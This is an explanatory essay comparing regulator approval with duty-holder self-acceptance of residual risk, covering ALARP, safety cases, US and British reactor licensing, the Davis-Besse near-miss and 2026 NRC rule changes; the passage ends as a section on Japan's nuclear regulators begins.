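# Who accepts residual risk: regulator approval and duty-holder self-acceptance compared

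## Residual risk and who can accept it

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen safeguards are in place. An oil platform with blast walls and shutdown valves can still burn, and an airliner that meets every design rule can still crash. Somebody has to decide whether the activity may go ahead. In some industries a public authority decides, by granting a licence or a certificate. In others the company or military commander that creates the risk decides, and the authority asks questions, inspects and, if necessary, orders a halt. Most arrangements mix the two, so it can be hard to tell who accepted a given risk.

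### The basic terms

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. Risk is the likelihood of that harm combined with its severity. *ALARP "at a glance"*, written by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, for its own inspectors, gives water on a staircase as an example of a hazard. The risk is the chance that someone slips on it, combined with how bad the fall would be. Mopping the stairs removes the hazard, while a handrail leaves it in place but lowers the risk. Some risk always remains unless the activity stops altogether, and HSE warns its inspectors that harm will sometimes occur even when an employer has done everything the law requires.

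Risk acceptance is the recorded decision, by a named person or body, that an activity may run with its residual risk. Running the activity without that record does not count as accepting the risk. The duty holder is the person or organisation that the law or the rules make responsible for controlling a risk, usually the one that creates it. Under self-acceptance, the duty holder decides that its own activity may run with the residual risk. Under regulator approval, the activity is unlawful until a public authority has found it safe enough.

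HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risks. Society tolerates a risk when it is willing to live with it for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly. Whoever accepts a risk nearly always does so partly on behalf of others, some of whom may object to having it imposed on them even if society tolerates it.

The usual British standard for reducing risk is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". A duty holder must keep reducing risk until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. This test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which put the burden of proving gross disproportion on the owner. A measure is therefore compulsory even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit.

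For sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* places this test between two boundaries. Above the upper boundary, the risk is intolerable and the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. Below the lower boundary, following up-to-date codes and good practice is enough. Between the two, the operator has to show that its own plant meets the test. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but said it did not intend to change the principles of the wider tolerability framework.

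A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It belongs to goal-setting regimes, which state the required safety result and leave the duty holder to choose and justify the means. Wilkinson, a former British offshore regulator then working for the Australian government, uses two old machinery laws in *Safety Cases* (2002) to contrast prescriptive and goal-setting rules. The Power Press Regulations of 1965 forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that dangerous parts be "securely fenced", and left the factory to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

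How detailed the rules are is a separate matter from who accepts the residual risk, though one affects the other. In *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a review for the British government, Decker (2018) observes that detailed rules put more of the responsibility on their writers, while goals put more of it on firms. He also found that purely rules-based or purely goals-based regulation is rare.

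### From licence to self-acceptance

Regulator approval is at one end of the range. A company that wants to run a reactor in Britain needs a nuclear site licence, which comes with 36 conditions, and breaking one is a criminal offence (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making*, 2024).

Under delegation, the regulator still issues the certificate in its own name, but it authorises outside people, often the applicant's own engineers, to make findings on its behalf. Airliner certification in the United States works partly this way.

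Under a safety case regime, the operator writes a safety case and the regulator accepts or rejects it. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, written to introduce the idea to American regulators, stresses that the case is an argument the company has to win. The company may not operate until it does. Wilkinson adds that the accepted document then binds the operator, since running the installation in any other way becomes an offence. The regulator accepts only the argument, and the operator still owns the risk and the continuing duty to reduce it. But because the regulator can prevent the activity by rejecting the argument, the arrangement is in practice much closer to a licence than the language of self-regulation suggests.

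Under self-acceptance with challenge, the operator judges that its risk is ALARP and starts work without needing anyone's permission. Challenge means that a regulator can question, inspect or take enforcement action, but does not itself accept the risk. Most British workplaces operate this way under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and new technology has not changed the principle. The minutes of a board meeting at HSE (2026) record that employers must identify and manage workplace risks, including those from their own use of AI.

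Under full self-acceptance, the organisation writes, judges and files its own safety argument, with no outside regulator to challenge it. Hopkins gives the example of the British air force's safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, which went through an internal meeting without outside scrutiny.

### Five questions inside "sign-off"

When people say that someone "signed off" a risk, they conflate five questions: who sets the criterion, who produces the evidence, who decides, who can stop the activity, and who is accountable for harm. These roles are usually split between different parties.

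Parliament and the courts laid down the ALARP test, and operators apply it. HSE also quotes the view of Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". When the organisation responsible for the risk also words the test, it can change what is weighed. The Ministry of Defence (2019), for example, defines ALARP so that the cost of a safety measure includes lost defence capability. An armed force has good reason to consider capability, but this definition also counts against any modification that keeps aircraft on the ground.

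The operator supplies the evidence under almost every arrangement, including licensing. A regulator who approves a plant is mostly judging a file that the applicant compiled. Wilkinson reports that inspectors have found poor installations with good safety cases and well-run installations with weak ones, which is why regulators keep checking after they accept the document.

The power to stop an activity is separate from the power to approve its start, and regulators may not use it. Lord Robens's committee (1972), whose inquiry led to the 1974 Act, found in *Safety and Health at Work* that factory inspectors could ask the courts for orders against dangerous plant but had made only twelve such applications in 1970. Inspectors visited one London asbestos firm many times between 1953 and 1968 and successfully prosecuted it in 1964. They knew that conditions there were bad but apparently never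 sought an order to put them right. Former employees later won large damages for asbestosis. The committee proposed that inspectors issue notices on their own authority, either an improvement notice with a deadline or a prohibition notice that halts a machine or process. Where danger was imminent, the halt would take effect at once and stay in force while the employer went to court.

Accountability for harm depends as much on the penalty as on who formally accepted the risk. Inspectors made some 300,000 visits in 1970 and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences, and the average fine for safety and health offences under the Factories Act was £40. The wording of the duty matters too. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, American regulators proposed a further $87 million in fines, partly over relief valves that fell short of an industry standard. BP's lawyers replied that the standard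 was only a recommended practice. Hopkins argues that a general duty to reduce risk removes that defence, because the court then asks what the company could reasonably have done, whether or not a rule required it. A regulator that has given its approval may share the blame. Wilkinson notes that when something goes wrong after a safety case has been accepted, the public tends to see it as the regulator's failure, even if the operator did not do what it promised.

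### A worked example

Suppose a plant employs a hundred workers, and each faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident there in any year. That comes to 0.01 expected deaths a year. A new safeguard would halve the risk for 25 years:

- deaths averted: 0.005 a year × 25 years = 0.125
- value at an illustrative £2 million per death averted: £250,000
- cost of the safeguard: £1 million
- ratio of cost to benefit: 4

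If the law sets a fixed risk limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, the plant passes without the safeguard because its risk is a tenth of the limit. The regulator only checks that the risk is below the limit, and the operator does not have to consider the safeguard. Whoever chose the limit has in effect accepted the remaining risk for every plant that meets it.

Under ALARP the operator has to judge whether costs of 4 times the benefits are grossly disproportionate. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a safeguard would fail at any ratio above 1. HSE says in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that it has no formula for "gross" and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to count. It records a rule of thumb that nuclear inspectors took from the regulator's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry: costs of up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to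 the public and 10 times for high ones. On that basis the operator can say that 4 is too much and leave the safeguard out.

An inspector could dispute this in several ways. If the true risk is 1 in 5,000, the benefit doubles and the ratio drops to 2. If the equipment will last 40 years, the ratio is 2.5. If an accident could also kill people outside the fence, the operator has left out part of the benefit and may also be using the wrong multiple. The operator could reply that HSE's method gives future benefits less weight, at an effective rate of 1.5 per cent a year, which reduces the £250,000 to about £210,000 and raises the ratio to about 4.8. But if HSE already recognises the safeguard as good practice for such plants, the operator would have to fit it or show that something else works at least as well, whatever the ratio, because HSE does not let a cost-benefit analysis undermine established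 good practice.

The £2 million can be disputed like any engineering estimate, and at £4 million the ratio would be 2. Hopkins thinks the whole method is unsound. He points out that, in one economist's published figures, the value of a life in Japan was at least 17 times its value in Taiwan, so a pipeline company that followed the method would spend far less on protecting people in poorer countries. He also reports that the British regulator has moved away from such calculations and towards good practice. The operator therefore has less freedom to judge than "self-acceptance" implies, at least in industries old enough to have a settled practice.

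### The case for leaving the decision with the duty holder

When the Robens committee reported, accidents at work were killing about 1,000 people a year in Britain and injuring half a million. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules governed workplace safety, some of them for trades that had almost disappeared. The committee concluded that primary responsibility "lies with those who create the risks and those who work with them".

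The committee had three main reasons. It blamed accidents chiefly on apathy, and thought that a mass of external rules made the apathy worse by teaching people that safety was an inspector's job. It thought frequent inspection of hundreds of thousands of workplaces plainly impracticable. It also had evidence that most accidents involved no clear breach of regulations. Inspectors had watched 140 building sites for six months in 1966 and found a clear breach in only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents. Later writers often give a different reason, that the people who run a plant understand it best. The committee did remark that a supervisor on the spot can see whether safety arrangements work, but this was not one of its main reasons.

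The Robens committee's doubts about licensing follow from this. It thought that licences take many officials to administer, that criteria general enough to cover every workplace are too vague to be much use, and that a licence may suggest that the authority granting it is in control. But the committee still recommended licensing for installations that hold highly dangerous materials and for especially hazardous work such as demolition, so its position does not support self-acceptance for catastrophic hazards.

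Wilkinson argues that only the operator can know a plant in the depth that safe management requires, because the regulator does not run it and cannot always be present. In a review of safety engineer Nancy Leveson's paper *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, he adds that offshore installations differ so much from one another, and change so fast, that rule-writers could never have kept up. He attributes the same conclusion to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster.

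One of Wilkinson's own examples, though, supports giving the analysis to the operator but not leaving the operator unsupervised. While preparing its safety case, the operator of a 1970s oil platform realised that long runs of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and it spent some £6 million on fixing this. Its staff were better placed than any official to notice the problem, but they noticed it when the law made them write an argument that a regulator would read.

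### The case for approval by a regulator

In the worked example, the company pays the £1 million and the workers bear the 0.125 expected deaths, which is the conflict of interest in its simplest form. *Risk Regulation, Management*, a report prepared for a British public inquiry, lists the profitability of running risks among the factors that weaken a firm's inclination to comply, and concern for reputation among those that may strengthen it. The Robens committee believed that employers and workers share more of an interest in safety than in most other matters. This is plausible for everyday accidents, because injuries are frequent and cost the employer money. It is much less plausible for a disaster that may never happen in a manager's career, when the safeguard has to be paid for from this year's budget.

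Even an honest team that sets out to show that its system is safe tends to find evidence that it is. Leveson raised this confirmation bias as a weakness of safety cases. Wilkinson agrees, and his remedy is rigorous challenge from a competent regulator. Bias alone therefore justifies having an outsider challenge the team's safety case, but not giving that outsider the final decision on whether to accept the risk.

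Harm to people who never consented is a stronger argument for approval. A worker knows that the plant is there and can join a union or leave. The Robens committee found that the main safety statutes protected employees and left the public outside what it called an "invisible ring-fence". In 1964 a crane jib at Brent Cross in London fell on a passing coach and killed seven passengers. In another case, a factory inspector told the owner of a laundry that a spin-dryer was defective, and the owner moved it to a self-service launderette that he also owned. The launderette had no employees, so the Acts did not apply there. The machine later injured two children very seriously.

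An inspector who challenges an operator after work has begun can correct a fault that shows up in small accidents. But the first clear sign of a fault in a reactor may be a disaster, which a later fine can't undo. For this reason, some of the scholars Decker surveys hold that prescriptive rules will always be necessary as a backstop where failure could be catastrophic.

However, regulator approval requires skilled staff, so regulators usually delegate some of the work to the applicant's engineers. These engineers already understand the design, and delegating to them lets the regulator keep its own few specialists for the novel or dangerous parts. This works as long as the regulator can still tell a good finding from a bad one. If it delegates more than it can understand and check, which is called over-delegation, the applicant is accepting its own risk while the public believes that an official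 has done so.

### How a regulator fails

Approval and challenge both depend on a regulator that is able and willing to say no. *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, an article by the American think tank Brookings written after the Fukushima accident, separates three kinds of regulatory failure. A regulator may lack the money and staff to watch an industry. It may have enough staff but lack skill, working from outdated science or managing its people badly. Or it may suffer from regulatory capture, in which its decisions are steered towards the interests of the industry it regulates and away from the public's. Brookings diagnosed capture in Japan, where it saw no sign that the nuclear regulator was short of resources.

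The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More money fixes understaffing but not capture. Training and better salaries bring in skill. Hopkins thinks that safety-case regulators need far higher pay than such agencies usually offer, because they must be able to talk to company risk managers as equals. Fixing capture requires making the agency more independent, through measures such as a separate ministry, a different source of funds, and limits on staff moving to the firms it oversees. Any of these weaknesses can lead to over-delegation. A regulator hands over findings when it has too few engineers to check them in time or too little expertise to check them at all, and a captured regulator may do so because the industry asked.

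Outsiders can't easily tell why a regulator fails to enforce its rules. Brookings reports that the inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found 24 cases in which plants had not reported equipment defects, and that the commission had imposed no penalties for such lapses in eight years. Capture would explain that, but so would poor management or a shortage of enforcement staff. Brookings blamed mainly weak enforcement, with only a degree of capture, though it also noted that the commission drew 90 per cent of its funding from industry fees and that one commissioner had voted on a matter benefiting companies with which he was negotiating a job. The Robens committee faced the same question with the asbestos firm. It attributed the inspectors' reluctance to seek court orders to powers that were too narrow and too drastic, and to inspectors' unfamiliarity with them. Elsewhere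 it mentioned that inspectors "naturally attach importance to the preservation of good working relationships with employers", which is one of the ways capture can begin.

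## Reactor licensing in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain both license power reactors, but they differ in who judges whether a plant is safe enough. In the United States, the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), makes that judgment. In Britain, the operator makes it and must defend it to the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which then permits or refuses particular steps.

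### The finding the NRC makes

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the NRC may license a reactor only if its operation will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define this level of safety. The NRC's regulations also set how sure it must be that a plant is safe. Before issuing an operating licence, it must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering the public and will comply with the rules.

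A federal appeals court partly defined "adequate protection" in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The judges held that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, but that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what level is adequate. It may consider cost when it asks for anything beyond that level. The law therefore requires adequate protection but leaves the NRC to decide how much protection that is. In practice, the agency presumes that a plant meeting all its rules provides it. The NRC's 1986 safety goals give some sense of scale. Under these goals, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living near a plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk from all other accidents. The NRC has never made this the legal definition of adequate protection.

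### Changes after the licence

The first American licences ran for 40 years, and the NRC has extended many of them by 20. Engineers learn much in that time, but the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits what the NRC can demand in response to what they learn. Before it imposes a new requirement on an existing plant, the NRC must show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. It can skip this analysis if the plant is breaking an existing requirement, if adequate protection depends on the change, or if the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate.

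ALARP puts the burden of proof on the operator rather than the regulator. An American regulator could not normally require an existing plant to add the safeguard in the earlier worked example, because it cost more than its measured benefit, whereas a British operator would have to justify leaving it out. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC's staff recommended filters on the containment vents of about thirty boiling-water reactors. They calculated that the filters would cost more than the benefits they could quantify, so they based their case partly on unquantified benefits, such as an extra layer of defence. The commissioners ended the work in 2015 without requiring filters.

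Operators can also make some changes to their plants without the NRC's approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a change needs approval only if it alters the technical specifications (the operating limits attached to the licence) or meets any of eight criteria. Four of these cover more than minimal increases in the frequency or consequences of accidents and malfunctions that the operator has already analysed. Two cover new kinds of accident or malfunction. The last two cover the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and departures from the established methods of analysis. For changes that don't need approval, the American system is self-acceptance with challenge. The operator applies the criteria itself, keeps the records and reports to the NRC at least every two years.

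An operator can be wrong about which changes are minor. Southern California Edison used this rule for most of the work when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year in service. Inspections then showed unexpected wear in many other tubes, and the company closed the plant permanently in 2013.

### British permissions

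Most of the 36 conditions on a British site licence require the operator to make and follow "adequate arrangements" for tasks such as producing safety cases or controlling modifications. The operator writes the safety case and judges whether the risk is ALARP. It must also put important proposals before its own nuclear safety committee. ONR's inspectors examine samples of the case and do not redo it.

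ONR can also set hold points, at which the operator must stop until ONR agrees in writing that it may continue. These typically include pouring the first safety-related concrete, loading fuel and restarting after a periodic shutdown. An operator grades each proposed modification to an existing plant by how much harm it could cause if designed or carried out badly. The operator sends the most serious modifications to ONR and handles the rest itself, much as an American operator does under 50.59.

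ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles* give inspectors numerical targets. For a member of the public off site, a new plant should at least keep the risk of death from accidents below 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in a million a year, inspectors need not press for improvements, but this does not mean ONR has accepted the risk, and the operator still has a legal duty to reduce it.

This makes the British regime a hybrid. The operator judges whether the risk is acceptable and answers for that judgment in court, but at the most important points it can't act until ONR agrees. In March 2018 EDF Energy shut down a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland for inspection and estimated that its ageing graphite core had about 370 cracks, more than the 350 its safety case allowed. The reactor stayed off while EDF wrote a new safety case, and in August 2020 ONR permitted a restart for about six months of operation.

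### Davis-Besse and the order the NRC did not issue

Davis-Besse, a plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, had a similar problem with cracks, but it kept running while its operator and the regulator argued.

In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A nozzle with such a crack can break off and leave a hole through which cooling water escapes. In August the NRC asked operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for the refuelling shutdown it had planned for the end of March 2002.

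The fullest account of what followed is *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The NRC's staff had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leakage were likely. The plant's technical specifications allowed no leakage through this boundary. But the staff believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for breach of the specifications, and nobody could get that proof without shutting the reactor down.

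The NRC staff drafted an order on another ground, that a hazardous condition might exist. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so the staff used its guidance on licence amendments, which sets out five safety principles. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five, and later that it probably failed that one too.

The draft order went to the commissioners on 21 November. At the end of the month the NRC told FirstEnergy about it and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand, and to shut down by 16 February 2002. One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", since such a small drop in temperature over seven weeks would hardly slow the cracks, but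 the staff thought that a dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly. The NRC accepted the offer within days and abandoned the order. After approving the delay, the staff learned that FirstEnergy had meant an operator who would also have other duties.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in mid-February and removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid. On 7 March it found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through the six inches of carbon steel, probably over several years. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained. It was not designed to hold pressure and had begun to bulge and crack. If it had failed, the cooling water would have escaped, and the core would probably have melted unless the emergency systems worked. The plant stayed shut for two years.

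### The risk estimate behind the delay

The NRC estimated the added risk of waiting in a few steps:

- frequency of a nozzle failing and causing a loss of coolant: 1 in 50 a year
- chance that such a loss damages the core, a figure supplied by FirstEnergy: 1 in 370
- added frequency of core damage: 1/50 × 1/370, or about 1 in 18,500 a year
- added chance of core damage over the seven weeks: about 1 in 200,000

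The last figure looks slightly low, since seven fifty-seconds of the annual rate is closer to 1 in 140,000. Even without that correction, the estimate exceeded the limits in the NRC's own guidance. The agency would generally refuse a licence change that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year, and the estimated annual increase was over five times that limit. For relaxing technical specifications, it treated an added probability above 1 in 2 million as unacceptable, and the estimated added probability was ten times that. Officials told GAO that the risk was temporary and that the NRC had allowed much higher risks elsewhere, but they had not recorded this reasoning when they made the decision.

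The estimate also left out corrosion. The staff knew that cooling water was leaking somewhere in the system, but apparently thought it would flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals. GAO's three consultants thought the staff should have known better, because this kind of corrosion had been found at French plants in the previous decade. In a 1994 internal memo, the NRC had recognised that leaks could corrode the lid, but it relied on analyses suggesting that this would take at least six to nine years to threaten the structure. The staff also did not calculate the uncertainty in their estimate, which the consultants believed was large enough to make the estimate's value questionable. In 2004 the NRC, through its programme for analysing near misses, put the chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown at about 6 in 1,000, based on the corrosion and other faults found at the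 plant.

Nobody could say afterwards how much the probability estimate had influenced the decision. One official wanted the plant shut by the end of December because the data could not support a low probability. Others accepted a February shutdown largely because of the estimate, and another ignored it. GAO could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable because so little of it was documented.

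### The Inspector General and the chairman

The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported on 30 December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part" by a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted an unreasonable standard, requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant. The official responsible for reactor regulation had told investigators that he never intended to issue the order, because he lacked a legal basis. The staff had not fully understood FirstEnergy's measures and had not documented their own analysis.

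NRC chairman Meserve (2003) replied nine days later on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He accepted the criticism about documentation and the measures but rejected nearly everything else. He wrote that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that nozzle cracking was no reason to stop the plant before February. The August request had expressly let operators justify a later date, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. The cracks, he added, were within the range the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticise the decision because of corrosion that nobody had known about.

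Meserve was right about the cracks, since the inspection supported the staff's judgement on the question they had asked. His defence is weaker for the agency as a whole, which had several chances to discover the corrosion. Resident inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and clogging the air monitors, but did not know what it could mean. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer and so inspected it less. In 2000 it discontinued its rarely used procedure for inspecting corrosion-control programmes. GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute the Inspector General's claim about the money, and because the NRC had not documented the key meeting, Meserve could not disprove the claim either.

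The operator, FirstEnergy, supplied much of the evidence, and some of it was false, which partly excuses the NRC staff. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing that the reactor could run past December, and it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

In its 28 years to 2004, the NRC had ordered an operating power plant to shut down only once, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after control-room staff fell asleep on duty. GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions and a way to spot declining safety early. The NRC rejected both recommendations, saying that its guidance was sufficient and that looking for early signs of decline would draw it into managing the plants.

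### Executive Order 14300

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, responded to the opposite complaint, that the NRC was too slow and too cautious. It set deadlines of 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and one year for a final decision on the continued operation of an existing one. It also required the NRC to enforce these deadlines with caps on the hourly fees it charges applicants, so the agency loses money if it overruns.

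The order also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations completely. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives it nine months for proposals and 18 months for final rules. In March 2026 officials said that they would meet the final deadline of 23 November (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). They missed it for several of the main rules. By September the chairman, Ho Nieh, was telling Reuters that the work would run well into 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The expected dates below come from Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), as updated on 1 September.

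| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Part 53, licensing of new reactor types | Final, in effect since 29 April 2026 |
| Use of data from government demonstration reactors | Final, announced 22 October 2026 |
| Faster contested hearings | Final, announced 30 October 2026 |
| Narrower role for the reactor safety advisory committee | Direct final rule, open for comment until 17 December |
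| Microreactors | Proposed, final rule expected January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed, final rule expected February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed, final rule expected February 2027 |

Part 53 gives applicants an alternative to rules that the NRC wrote mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water. It sets performance requirements that applicants can try to meet with any reactor technology. A 2019 law, not the executive order, required the rule, and the NRC finished it more than a year before that law's deadline, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) notes. Part 53 changes how applicants show that a design is safe, but not the statutory test of adequate protection.

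The October rules mostly affect evidence and timing. Applicants can now support a commercial application with test results from reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. They must still identify differences in design, site or hazards, and the NRC still makes its own evaluation (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Hearings on contested applications will start during the technical review. The NRC aims to finish most hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months. Earlier hearings often took several years (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026).

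The advisory committee rule is more worrying for old plants. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC wants the committee, a statutory panel of independent experts, to concentrate on new designs and important safety issues. Gayed (2026), who welcomes the change in the investment newsletter *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, says that it ends mandatory committee review for 85 licence renewals. Scarce experts are probably most useful on unfamiliar designs, but Davis-Besse was a familiar design and the danger there came from age.

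### Dropping the duty to keep doses low

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to end the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a duty closely related to ALARP. ALARA obliges power plants, hospitals and other licensees to keep doses as far below the limits as is practical. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) describes the replacement as a "graded approach", with stricter measures as a worker's potential dose nears the limit. Nieh said that the NRC was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the limits would not change. He expected little difference at existing large plants, but thought that clearer requirements would help companies designing smaller reactors to move faster.

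The NRC also argued that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. Yet according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), it is keeping the linear no-threshold model, under which every dose adds risk in proportion to its size. At a common working figure of 5 per cent added risk of fatal cancer per sievert, a worker who receives the annual limit of 50 millisieverts takes on a risk of 1 in 400, and one who receives 1 millisievert takes on a risk of 1 in 20,000. The NRC may be right that effects at low doses are too small to detect, but its own model implies that they exist. Without ALARA, the NRC in effect accepts any dose below the limit, provided that the licensee takes the graded measures.

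Other parts of the proposal caused confusion. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists higher thresholds for public doses and effluents among the changes. An NRC staff member quoted by ASNT (2026), a professional society for industrial testing, said that one disputed figure, 25 millirem, only triggers reporting, and that licensees would still have to record their effluents down to zero. Several participants at the same meeting said that the comment period was too short for such large changes, but the NRC refused to extend it. McGuire, for the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, backed keeping the no-threshold model but had concerns about other parts of the rule.

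### Independence and speed

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American think tank, said in September 2026 that the president's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC. One reason it gave was that the agency must now submit regulatory changes to the White House for approval. Nieh replied that the NRC follows general administration policy, like other agencies, but that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions". He also told Murphy that 18 months was a target and that the NRC would take longer if safety required it.

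They were partly talking about different things, since the think tank's example concerns who sets the criterion and Nieh was defending the NRC's freedom to decide individual cases under it. An agency could lose much of its control over the criterion and still decide individual cases freely. But political pressure can also reach individual decisions, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said that the president had given no cause. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) found that White House review of an NRC rule takes 70 days on average, before the public has seen the proposal.

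The case for speed is still serious. Approvals used to take several years, and an applicant pays for its staff and borrowed money throughout. If a delayed reactor would have replaced a coal plant, people also breathe dirtier air in the meantime. None of this appears in a finding of adequate protection, and a regulator attracts more blame for an accident than for a reactor that nobody built. A deadline corrects the resulting bias toward delay. However, it also puts pressure on a reviewer with an unanswered question to stop asking, and the Davis-Besse staff already had too little time and information.

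### Can self-acceptance produce too much caution?

British critics make the same complaint about their system, which leaves the judgment with the operator. In 2025 the government appointed a nuclear regulatory taskforce under John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading. The taskforce concluded in its final report that November that nuclear regulation had become too complex and too risk-averse, and that it often imposed costs out of proportion to the benefits. Its 47 recommendations included a single lead regulator for each project and a more proportionate use of ALARP.

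In theory, ALARP should prevent excessive spending on safety. Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each faces a 1 in a million chance a year of dying in an accident there. That is 0.01 expected deaths a year, or 0.6 over the plant's 60-year life. At £2 million per death averted, removing the risk would be worth £1.2 million. Even after doubling this, as the nuclear inspectors' rule of thumb did for low risks to the public, the operator could refuse any safeguard costing more than £2.4 million. The true ceiling would be higher, because a serious accident also forces people from their homes and contaminates land.

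An operator waiting at a hold point may fit a safeguard rather than argue that it is not reasonably practicable. A new station of 3,200 megawatts, selling power at an assumed £50 per megawatt-hour, earns about £3.8 million a day, or £27 million a week. If ONR's inspectors doubt the case for leaving out a £20 million safeguard, and settling the matter would delay the start by a week, fitting the safeguard is cheaper. The operator then records its own decision that the measure was reasonably practicable, even if ONR never demanded it, and the next operator has to explain why it should do less. ONR's inspectors do not pay for the safeguard, and customers may end up paying for much of it.

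It is hard to establish how often this happens. EDF said in 2024 that adapting its French reactor design to British requirements at Hinkley Point C had meant 7,000 substantial changes, with 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete. But EDF has an interest in blaming the rules because the project is late and expensive, and the totals do not show which changes were worth making.

The incentive reverses once a reactor is running. Davis-Besse earned money every day that the argument continued, and the NRC thought that it, rather than the operator, needed proof. At Hunterston the reactor was off, so the delay cost EDF money and gave ONR time. A strong challenger that can push an operator into overspending before start-up may therefore still struggle to stop it from underspending ten years later.

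## Japan's nuclear regulators before and after Fukushima

From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) reviewed Japan's reactors on behalf of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which issued the licences. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which has more independence and stronger powers. The NRA has since refused a reactor outright, which NISA never did. But it accepted falsified earthquake data for the Hamaoka plant and learned of the fraud only from an outside tip.

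### What NISA left to the operators

Much of the evidence about NISA comes from *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed the commission (NAIIC) to investigate the accident.

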